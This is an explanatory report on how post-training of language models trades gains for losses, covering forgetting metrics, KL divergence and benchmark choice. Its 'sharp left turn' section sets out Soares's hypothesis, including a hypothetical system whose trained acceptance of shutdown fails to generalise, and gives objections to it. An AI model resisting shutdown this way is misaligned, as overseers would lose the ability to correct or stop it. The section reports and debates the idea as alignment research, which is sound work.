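# Capability trade-offs after training, and what they show about how general a gain is

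## Gains, losses and the question of generality

A capability trade-off is a gain in one ability of a language model that comes with a loss in another. It can appear whenever developers train an existing model further on a single subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. Its score rose from 75.5% to 87.4% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, but fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

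People tend to judge how general a gain is by whether other abilities got worse. They may conclude that the model only became better at one kind of exam if instruction following got worse, or that it became more capable in general if nothing did. Whether either conclusion holds depends on how training changes a model and what the tests measure.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, so a language model is in effect a probability distribution over possible outputs. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably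 answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that it is Paris.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates fixed example answers written by people or a stronger model. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on better-chosen text.

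Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example answers. The current model writes several answers to one problem, and a program scores each one, usually by checking the final answer against the known one. The algorithm then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. A common variant subtracts this average from each score, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. The updated model then writes the next batch. This training is called on-policy because the model learns from answers it has just produced. A final-answer check gives no credit for anything else in the answer, such as keeping to a word limit or admitting doubt.

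The starting model is the model before the training under study. In the opening case it was a base model, but in other experiments it has already been instruction-tuned. This affects how to interpret a gain, because a base model can improve on many tests just by learning to answer in the expected form.

### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks measure the target task, which the training is meant to improve, and the others are off-target tests. For a model trained on mathematics, MATH500 measures the target task and IFEval is off-target.

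The usual score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt. Pass@N is the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, and it can get worse while accuracy improves.

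A benchmark score depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. Lambert notes that changing a prompt's formatting can take a model's performance from 60% to near zero with the same weights. A poor score may also reflect poor elicitation, where elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through better prompts, repeated sampling or a little further training. Scores also vary by chance. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most post-training benchmarks with the evaluation setup held constant. Compared with that variation, the fall of 6.6 points on IFEval is probably more than noise, although Cheng and colleagues took only one response per prompt on that test.

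### KL divergence

Researchers often want to know how far training has moved a model, apart from whether it got better or worse. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For example, a question might have two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". The starting model gives each half the time, and the trained model gives "yes" 90% of the time. With the trained model as P, the starting model as Q and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

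The order of the two models matters. With the starting model as P, the same change gives 0.511. If training raises "yes" to 99%, the result is 0.637 with the trained model as P and 1.614 with the starting model as P. As "yes" approaches certainty, the first figure levels off at ln 2, about 0.693. The second grows without limit, because the starting model still gives "no" a probability of one half while the trained model gives it a probability close to zero.

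Researchers put the two models in the divergence in either order. Lambert describes the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward during RL to keep the model near its starting point. This version puts the trained model first. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) put the starting model first when they used the divergence to predict how much a model forgets. Figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable. Researchers cannot sum over all possible texts for real models, so they sample answers from P and average the difference in log-probability.

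KL divergence measures how far a model's output distribution has moved, but not whether the change is harmful. In the example above, it is 0.368 whether "yes" is right or wrong.

### Negative transfer, forgetting and trade-off

These three terms overlap, and papers do not always keep them apart. The difference lies in what one compares the trained model with.

Negative transfer means that training on one task makes a model worse at another than it would have been without that training. Suppose a model scores 60 on instruction following. One copy is trained on instruction data and reaches 75. Another is trained on mathematics first, then on the same instruction data, and reaches 70. This is negative transfer even though the second copy improved by ten points, because it would have scored five points higher without the mathematics training.

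Forgetting means losing something the model could do before, so the natural comparison is with the starting model. It is the form negative transfer takes when a model is trained on tasks one after another. The copy that reached 70 shows no forgetting on its overall score, but it might still have forgotten particular items. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count forgetting question by question because learning one fact does not make up for losing another, and an average can hide both changes. They add that when an answer goes from right to wrong, it may be a failure of elicitation, with the knowledge still in the model.

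A trade-off requires both a gain and a loss. If a model follows instructions less well after mathematics training and its mathematics has not improved, the training has only caused forgetting. Even when there is both a gain and a loss, the trade-off may be avoidable, because a single training run shows only that one recipe produced them together. Another recipe might produce the gain without the loss.

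### Earlier forms of the problem

Forgetting is one of the oldest known defects of neural networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve the number one, until it had learned them thoroughly, and then on the 17 that involve the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% five trials later, and to zero after 15 trials. McCloskey and Cohen called this effect catastrophic interference. It occurred when the network learned the two sets in turn, not when it learned them together. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget, but gradually.

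According to the explanation French reports, a network forgets because it keeps all it has learned in one shared set of weights. This sharing lets it generalise from old cases to new ones, but also lets new learning overwrite old. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making the internal patterns for different inputs overlap less, but the networks then generalised less well to new examples. So even in these small networks, a lack of interference could mean that little was being shared.

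French's review also contains an early version of the distinction between a lost ability and a hidden one. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten. It often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases where it did not.

The term negative transfer comes from research on transfer learning, in which a developer trains a model on one task to help it learn another. Sometimes the earlier training makes the model worse at the new task instead. In post-training, the concern is usually that the model will lose abilities it already had, and the newer literature uses the same vocabulary for both problems. For instance, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an index that compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gain in mathematics. A value below zero indicates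 that performance outside mathematics got worse.

The best-known early case in language models dates from 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model then learned to score well with that second model. Its performance on public language benchmarks fell. As Lambert recounts, the developers countered this by mixing the original pretraining objective, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. Such losses became known as the alignment tax, meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. Post-training now has many more stages, so the size of the tax in 2022 is weak evidence about current models. The concern has also partly reversed, since the fear about reasoning training is that it makes models more able but worse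 behaved.

Researchers disagree about how much of a problem catastrophic forgetting remains. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another without forgetting what they learned earlier. Harmon and colleagues compared widely used models before and after post-training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than research on sequential training had led them to expect. Both accounts can be right if developers' training methods differ from laboratory setups. One early result supports this explanation. Pretraining a small network on a random sample from a highly structured domain eliminated catastrophic interference in its later learning, and language models are pretrained extensively.

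### From losses to generality

A gain is general if it also appears on off-target tests and neither answer format nor shared content explains it. Huan and colleagues ask whether progress in mathematics reflects broader problem-solving ability or "just narrow overfitting", and they sensibly look for the answer in other domains. A shortcut is to check those domains only for losses, and to conclude that the gain was narrow if there is a loss and general if there is none.

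Neither inference follows from the definitions. A gain can spread widely and still come with a loss, as with the mathematics-trained model in the opening case, which also improved on tests of coding and planning. A model that had merely memorised the answers to the 500 problems in MATH500 might get no worse at anything, but its gain would be limited to those problems.

A loss may still be evidence that a gain is narrow, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each kind of gain comes with a loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of general gains and 80% of narrow gains come without a measurable loss, and that the two kinds are equally likely before testing. Finding no loss then raises the probability that the gain is general from 50% to only 53%, while finding a loss lowers it to 33%. If narrow gains nearly always came with losses, finding none would be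 strong evidence of generality. The value of testing for losses therefore depends largely on whether a training method can produce a narrow gain without affecting other capabilities.

### The sharp left turn

The difference matters particularly to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that at some point an AI system will begin to work well in domains far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not generalise along with its capabilities. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

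Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that these lessons have a simple common structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many separate facts about counting apples. Almost any kind of training therefore pushes a system towards general competence. On this view, the system could use that competence for many different goals, and no similarly strong force pushes it towards the goals its developers intended. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success and produced people who enjoy food and sex, but once people could reason in the abstract, they did not adopt reproductive success as their goal, and they invented condoms.

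In a hypothetical case, a team trains a system in many games to accept being switched off, and the training appears to work. When the system's capabilities generalise, its skill at avoiding errors of reasoning carries over to new situations, but its acceptance of shutdown does not, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Soares does not count good answers to moral questions before that point as much evidence against the prediction that capabilities will carry over in this way and trained acceptance will not. He concedes that this makes the prediction hard to test early, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

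One commenter on the post objects to the hypothesis on the grounds that any workable approach to alignment will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so the analogy alone cannot show which approaches fail. The commenter also asks why a system would not learn to think accurately about science well before it learns to pursue goals coherently. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much supervision an AI system will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

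The hypothesis concerns what happens to alignment once capabilities generalise broadly, so an experiment can test it only if the capability gain is shown to be general. Reasoning training can look like a small-scale model of this, especially since *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models which reason better often follow instructions less well. But if the gain is confined to mathematics, neither a drop in good behaviour nor the lack of one is evidence about the hypothesis. The experimenter also has to show that the behaviour under test is related to the system's aims, since ignoring a word limit is very different from resisting shutdown.

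## How to measure a loss

The simplest way to measure a loss is to subtract the score before training from the score after it. Researchers have devised several other measures, and each can miss losses that another would detect.

### Change in average score

Researchers often measure a loss as the change in a model's average score across many tests. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) measure retention by the change in a model's average accuracy over nine categories of earlier ability, from writing code to refusing harmful requests.

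An average can barely change even when the individual scores change a lot. In one run from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B-Base lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 64.2% to 54.3%. Its helpfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 94.4% to 79.3%, but its score on HaluEval, a test about invented facts, rose from 54.7% to 76.0%. The average of the three scores fell by only 1.2 points. Without HaluEval, it would have fallen by 12.5 points, so the measured loss depends heavily on which tests are averaged.

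How much a ten-point drop matters depends on the starting score. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a fall from 35% to 25% removes the model's entire advantage over guessing, while a fall from 90% to 80% leaves most of it.

### Backward transfer

When a model learns several tasks in a row, there are many "before" scores to choose from. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, chose the score that the model had on each task just after training on it. They test the model on every task after each stage and write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. With T tasks in all, backward transfer is

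BWT = [ Σ ( R(T, i) − R(i, i) ) ] / (T − 1)

where the sum runs over every task except the last. A negative value means that later training has, on average, made the model worse at earlier tasks.

Suppose a model learns to translate, then to summarise, then to write code. Its translation score falls from 80% just after it learns to translate to 60% at the end of training. Its summarising score rises from 70% just after it learns to summarise to 75% at the end. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, (−20 + 5)/2 = −7.5 points. Coding doesn't count, because no training follows it.

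Backward transfer is an average, so gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. It also favours models that learned little, since they have little accuracy to lose. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Small networks trained separately, one for each version, had a backward transfer of zero, but their average accuracy was only 56% after one pass through the data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's proposed method, which adjusts any update that would increase the error on stored examples of earlier tasks, reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points. They use backward transfer mainly to choose between models with similar average accuracy.

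A language model can also forget little because it learned little. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in succession. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a backward transfer of −13.9 points. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself, gave −1.0. Their own method gave −2.3, so it forgot slightly more than self-distillation, but it finished with a higher average accuracy (65.5% against 61.2%). On summarising meetings, the self-distilled model finished at 27.8, while ordinary fine-tuning finished at 59.2 despite its forgetting, so the self-distilled model probably never learned that task well.

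Most comparisons in this report have only two stages: all the training that produced the starting model, and the training under study. Backward transfer then has a single term, so it equals the change in score. It is mainly useful when a developer trains a model in several stages and wants to know how each stage affected what the model learned in earlier ones.

### The Transferability Index

Neither measure so far takes account of how much the model gained on its target task. Huan and colleagues divide the one by the other. For each test, they first compute a relative gain:

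relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average the relative gains over the mathematics tests and, separately, over a group of off-target tests. The index is

TI = 100 × (mean relative gain off target) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

They compute it separately for other kinds of reasoning, such as coding and planning, and for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They count any value above zero as positive transfer.

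This works tolerably when the starting scores and the gain in mathematics are both fairly large. The invented cases below show what happens otherwise.

| Case | Mathematics | Off-target test A | Off-target test B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 → 60 | 50 → 55 | 80 → 76 | 5 |
| Small gain in mathematics | 40 → 41 | 50 → 55 | 80 → 76 | 100 |
| Small fall in mathematics | 40 → 39 | 50 → 55 | 80 → 76 | −100 |
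| Low starting score in mathematics | 4 → 24 | 50 → 55 | 80 → 76 | 0.5 |
| Low starting score off target | 40 → 60 | 2 → 6 | 80 → 40 | 150 |

In the first four cases the off-target results are identical, with a mean relative gain of 2.5%. The index still ranges from −100 to 100, because it divides by the change in the mathematics score. When that change is a gain of only one point, ordinary noise can alter the index completely. If the measured gain had been half a point, the index would have been 200, and with two points it would have been 50. The index is also positive when both averages fall, even though the model has become worse.

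The last case is the most misleading. Test A rises by only four points, from 2 to 6, but that is a relative gain of 200%. Test B falls from 80 to 40, a relative change of −50%. The mean relative change is +75%, so the index shows strong positive transfer even though the model's average off-target score has dropped by 18 points.

Real data can produce the same effect. In Huan and colleagues' study, some starting scores are around 10%, and one model has an index above 700 after a modest gain in mathematics. To avoid this, a paper can report the gain in mathematics and the off-target changes as separate numbers, in points, with the starting scores beside them.

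### Counting answers that change

All these measures start from test averages. Harmon and colleagues instead compare a model's answers to the same question before and after training. There are four possible outcomes:

| Before | After | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retention |
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting |
| Wrong | Right | Backward transfer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting is the share of questions that go from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues use "backward transfer" for the share that go from wrong to right, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for the net effect of gains and losses. To avoid confusion, this report calls Harmon and colleagues' measure the "item-level gain".

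Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After training, it gets 12 of those 60 wrong and 15 of the other 40 right, so its score rises from 60% to 63%. Measured over all 100 questions, forgetting is 12% and the item-level gain is 15%, and the difference between them is the change in the average score.

Harmon and colleagues found a case where losses and gains nearly cancelled out. When Qwen's developers tuned their 32-billion-parameter coding model to follow instructions, forgetting was 8.4% and the item-level gain was 7.6%, after a correction for guessing. Someone who looked only at the average would have seen a change of less than one point and might have concluded that training had not changed the model's abilities.

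### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some answers change merely because the model guessed. If two models guess independently on every question of a yes-or-no test, 25% of the questions will appear forgotten, because the first model is right on half of them and the second is wrong on half of those.

Harmon and colleagues estimate this effect by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the wrong answers make up a share of 1 − a, and all of them come from guesses. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should be one lucky one, so the lucky share is

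x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

With an accuracy of 80% and four options, 20% of the answers are wrong, 6.7% are lucky, and the model really knows 73.3%. An answer goes from right to wrong by chance when the model was lucky before and is wrong afterwards. The correction multiplies the two shares and subtracts the result from the raw count:

corrected forgetting = raw forgetting − x(before) × (1 − a(after))

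If the result is negative, they set it to zero. They correct the item-level gain in the same way, and the amount they subtract turns out to be the same. The correction therefore makes both the loss and the gain look smaller, but doesn't change the difference between them unless one of them reaches zero.

Their worked example miscalculates the corrected figure. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and they give the corrected figure as "about 6%". Their formula subtracts 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, which leaves 8%. The error and the formula are the same in the first version, from October 2025, and the ICLR 2026 version. The example also relies on the unstated assumption that no answer went from wrong to right. Otherwise raw forgetting would be more than the ten-point fall in accuracy. These slips in an illustration don't in themselves cast doubt on the measurements.

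The independence assumption matters more. Harmon and colleagues assume that guesses before and after training are independent, but multiplying the two overall shares requires the stronger assumption that a question the model guessed on before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. In reality, a model that didn't know an answer before training often still doesn't know it.

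Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and training doesn't change it. It knows 73.3% of the answers before and after training and guesses the other 26.7%. If it guesses independently each time, a guessed question goes from right to wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so 5% of all answers appear forgotten. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20 = 1.3%, so the estimated forgetting is 3.7% when it should be zero.

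The error can also go the other way. A model may guess the same plausible option each time. If all its guesses repeat, guessing produces no changes, and the formula removes 1.3 points of real forgetting. A model that can rule out two of the four options also guesses better than the formula assumes.

Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, so its scores give a rough idea of the size of the error. It showed 1.3% forgetting and a 1.4% item-level gain. If it had guessed afresh each time on four-option questions, we would expect, by the reasoning above, about 3% forgetting after the correction. So its guesses probably tended to repeat, and differences of a point or two between models mean little. Harmon and colleagues also ran each test at least three times and counted forgetting only where two runs agreed before training and again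 after it. The results correlated strongly with the corrected figures, which supports the ranking of models and subjects more than the exact percentages. A more direct check would be to run the starting model twice and count how many answers change.

The share of problems a model forgets also can't exceed the share it could solve beforehand. The base 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved only 3.7% of the mathematics problems that require a written answer. After instruction tuning, the model had forgotten 1.6% of the full set, or more than two-fifths of the problems it had solved.

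### What Harmon and colleagues found

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to roughly 30 pairs of models across nearly 100 sub-tests. Each pair consists of a widely used model and the one it came from. They classify corrected forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives the overall results by type of training.

| Training | Forgetting | Item-level gain |
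|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model, apart from one exception | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with 21.4% forgetting. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and attribute most of the forgetting to the model's failure to follow the prompt; it sometimes answered in random languages. They also attribute much of the gain from training base models to better instruction following. The forgetting and gain columns therefore reflect instruction following as well as knowledge.

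Results varied most for reasoning training with a lot of data. OpenMath2, a mathematics model, had the highest forgetting in the study at 28.8%. Its listed ceilings match those of the Llama base model, so it appears to have been compared with that model rather than an instruction-tuned one. Two models trained to reason about code showed forgetting of 14.9% and 17.7%. The OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broader mixture, ranged from 2.9% to 12.6%.

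Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, and losses in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call Culture and Knowledge. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained from a base model, is typical. Its forgetting was 15.7% in Culture and 13.2% in Knowledge, but 2.8% in logic and 1.5% in multiple-choice mathematics. It gained 54.8% on mathematics problems with written answers.

The names of these categories are broader than what the tests measure. Culture consists of two sub-tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. Knowledge includes object counting and reading comprehension as well as general facts. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the sub-tests partly by whether they showed similar patterns of forgetting, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between groups. The results are good evidence that losses are uneven, but weak evidence that reasoning training erases knowledge of culture.

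Larger models usually forgot less, though not in every category. In instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 models, overall forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Forgetting in the Knowledge category rose from 6.8% at 3 billion to 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion.

Harmon and colleagues also looked for causes. Models trained on a narrow range of data tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. Models trained on little data forgot little, but there was no clear trend among those trained on a lot. They found no systematic difference between SFT and RL. Other researchers had recommended averaging a model's weights with those of its starting model, but this did not reliably help. One averaged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer.

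These comparisons can't isolate a cause, because the released models differ in starting point, size, data and training method all at once. Each model also reflects only one choice of training settings.

### Plotting gain against retention

A better way to compare training methods is to train many models with each method, varying the settings. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with dozens of models trained with SFT and RL. They plotted each model's performance on the new task against its performance on earlier tasks, then drew a Pareto frontier for each method, the line through the models that no other model from that method beats on both axes.

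Suppose one method produces three models. Model A gains 20 points on the target task and loses 10 elsewhere, B gains 18 and loses 2, and C gains 15 and loses 4. C is not on the frontier, because B gains more and loses less. A and B are both on it, because A gains two more points than B but loses eight more, and choosing between them depends on how much those eight points matter.

There is reason to expect each training method to produce a curve of trade-offs between learning and forgetting, not a single best point. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that a developer can avoid all forgetting by not training the model, and can make it learn more by changing more of its weights, in larger steps and for longer. Testing one model from each method therefore reveals very little about the range of outcomes.

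The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is usually the setting that matters most. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). The combination with the lower values scored 1.03 points less on the tool-use test, a difference of one question out of 97, but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. A researcher who picked the model with the best tool-use score would have chosen the higher values and concluded that SFT causes severe forgetting.

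The choice of learning rates can change which method appears to forget less. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Biderman and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning, using the learning rate at which each learned best, and concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result with a single learning rate for each method, but reports that across a range of learning rates, some fully fine-tuned models learned more and forgot less than the LoRA models. Full fine-tuning had appeared to cause more forgetting because the original comparison tested it only at its most aggressive setting.

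A lower learning rate doesn't always preserve more of a model's other abilities. In the Qwen3-14B-Base experiments of *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, one pass through the data at the higher rate raised the score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 14.7% to 44.3%, and left IFEval at 54.3%. One pass at a fifth of that rate raised AIME24 to only 28.7%, and IFEval fell more, to 40.5%. A second pass at the lower rate brought AIME24 up to 39.0% but hardly changed IFEval. Researchers therefore have to try a range of settings to find out which one preserves the most.

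Joshi and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing one model from the frontier. The first is to add the gain and the change in retention and choose the model with the highest total. For A and B above, the totals are 10 and 16, so this rule selects B. The second is to set the largest acceptable loss and choose the model with the biggest gain within it. A limit of 10 points would favour A. Neither rule is neutral, because the first gives a point of tool use the same weight as a point of average retention, and the second depends on the limit chosen.

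The frontier has weaknesses too. The best score among several dozen models is partly luck, so researchers should choose models on one set of questions and report results on another. Joshi and colleagues did this for every test except tool use, which had too few questions to split. A method also tends to look better when its developers try more settings, so a fair comparison requires a similar search for each method. If the retention axis is an average, gains on some items can cancel out losses on others, so researchers can plot item-level forgetting instead.

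## Choosing the tests and the comparison models

Researchers can find a loss only in the abilities they test, and every test measures its ability imperfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that AI researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. But the model may have seen the questions during training, some of the official answers may be wrong, and just changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score sharply. Using several tests for each ability helps, as long as they don't all have the same fault.

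### A broad set of tests

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 existing benchmarks into an unusually broad set of off-target tests. It divides a model's abilities into three groups: what the model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. The table lists each benchmark once, although several test abilities in more than one group.

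| Group | Abilities | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Knowledge, mathematics and code; reasoning; use of supplied text; sticking to the facts; coping with rewording, new domains and other languages | MMLU-Pro, PopQA, GSM8K, LiveMathBench, HumanEval, MBPP, MATH, SuperGPQA, HotpotQA, BoolQ, RAGTruth, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, MGSM, XTREME |
| Does by default | Willingness to answer; amount of information given; style and length | HarmBench, ELI5, MT-Bench, OASST1 |
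| Carries out instructions | Following instructions; output format; use of tools; consistency over several turns; long documents; citations | IFEval, FollowBench, BFCL, MNMS, StructFlowBench, RULER, LongBench-V2, QASPER |

Thede and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on two mixtures, one of general and legal data and one of general and medical data. They used two training methods, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.

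The main example is the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval. Someone who ran only these two tests would have concluded that the training did no harm. But the model's score for multilingual robustness, which combines school mathematics in ten languages with reading comprehension in six, fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a starting score of 70% would have dropped to about 58.5%. The model's answers also became 4.3% shorter, which may not be a loss.

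This case shows forgetting but not a trade-off. On LegalBench, the legal reasoning benchmark that Thede and colleagues used to check the target task, the same model's score changed by between −0.8% and +0.1%, depending on the training method. They note that a public benchmark may only partly reflect what the training data teach, so the model may have improved at legal work in ways that LegalBench doesn't measure.

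Across the seven models, SFT did much more damage than DPO, with average losses of 12.7% and 2.7% when the amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size were matched. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models lost 29.4% in multilingual robustness, 16.6% in consistency over several turns and 13.5% in following instructions. The Gemma models lost 11.3% in knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and code. The Qwen models were steadier on most abilities, and larger models were not consistently safer than small ones.

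The largest loss in the study by Thede and colleagues may not be a real loss. They cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and measured how often the models still tried to respond. This rate fell by 54.9% in the Gemma models, but declining to answer may be the right response when there is no question. They accept that some changes in default behaviour are improvements for some uses, so a researcher should decide before training which direction counts as worse.

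The first group also doesn't quite measure a model's best performance, because every model received the same fixed prompts. A lower score there may only mean that the prompts failed to elicit an ability the model still has. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring change relative to the starting score makes models that start high look more stable than models that start low.

### Tests of combined skills

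A long list of tests can still miss a change if each test covers only part of a skill. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to combine several facts, such as ordering historical events. They first checked that the model gave each date correctly and consistently when they reworded the question, and that it could answer each part of the problem separately. Among the problems that passed both checks, they counted how often the model still got the whole problem wrong.

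Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 88% to 90% on individual facts. When they had to combine two known facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of the time. A test of factual knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. However, the percentages come from only 17, 25 and 19 problems respectively, and the three models were trained from different starting models. The "collapse" in the paper's title refers to this failure to combine known facts, not to a measured fall from an earlier score.

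A second experiment is more informative about training because Yu and colleagues made three versions of the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same problems.

| Training | Knows the facts | Fails to combine two | Fails to combine four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| SFT on final answers | 85.3% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 85.8% | 23.5% | 76.9% |
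| RL | 87.1% | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Factual knowledge varied by about three points, while the failure rate with four facts varied by 52, mostly because RL improved it. Yu and colleagues also conclude that SFT on written-out reasoning can damage the ability to combine facts, since failures rose from 69.8% to 76.9%. This is weak evidence, because the first figure comes from 53 problems and has a margin of error of about 12 points. Although combining facts was the target task here, the experiment still shows why off-target tests should include tasks that draw on several skills at once. Performance on such tasks can change greatly while scores on the separate skills barely move.

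### Tests that cannot show a loss

Some tests are insensitive to changes in ability because their questions are too easy or too hard for the starting model. Suppose that training halves the odds of a right answer on every question, and that all questions within a test are equally difficult. On a test where the model starts at 50%, its score drops 17 points, to 33%. On a test where it starts at 98%, its score drops only to 96%, and on one where it starts at 2%, its score drops to 1%.

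A test that the starting model already gets almost entirely right can hide a considerable loss. At the other extreme, DeepHermes-3 knew the facts for 15 problems in Yu and colleagues' hardest group but failed all of them, so further training could not have lowered its score on them. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing.

Whether a test is at its floor depends on which "before" score the researcher uses. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in succession, one of which was finding the shortest route through a map. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with SFT scored 3.3% on this task before any training, 72.8% just after learning it, and 5.7% after three more tasks. The final score shows a loss of 67 points compared with the model that had just learned the task,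 but no loss compared with the starting model.

An old test can also hide a loss. Luo and colleagues criticise an earlier study that found little forgetting, because its datasets were two to seven years older than the model. They argue that the model's pretraining data probably included similar material, which could make the abilities easier to retain. They chose tasks released between May and October 2025 on which the starting model scored poorly, and measured how unlikely the correct answers were under that model. Their measure is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token given the correct preceding ones. An average of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% per token, and an average of 2.3 to about 10%. The average was generally higher for the new tasks than for the old ones.

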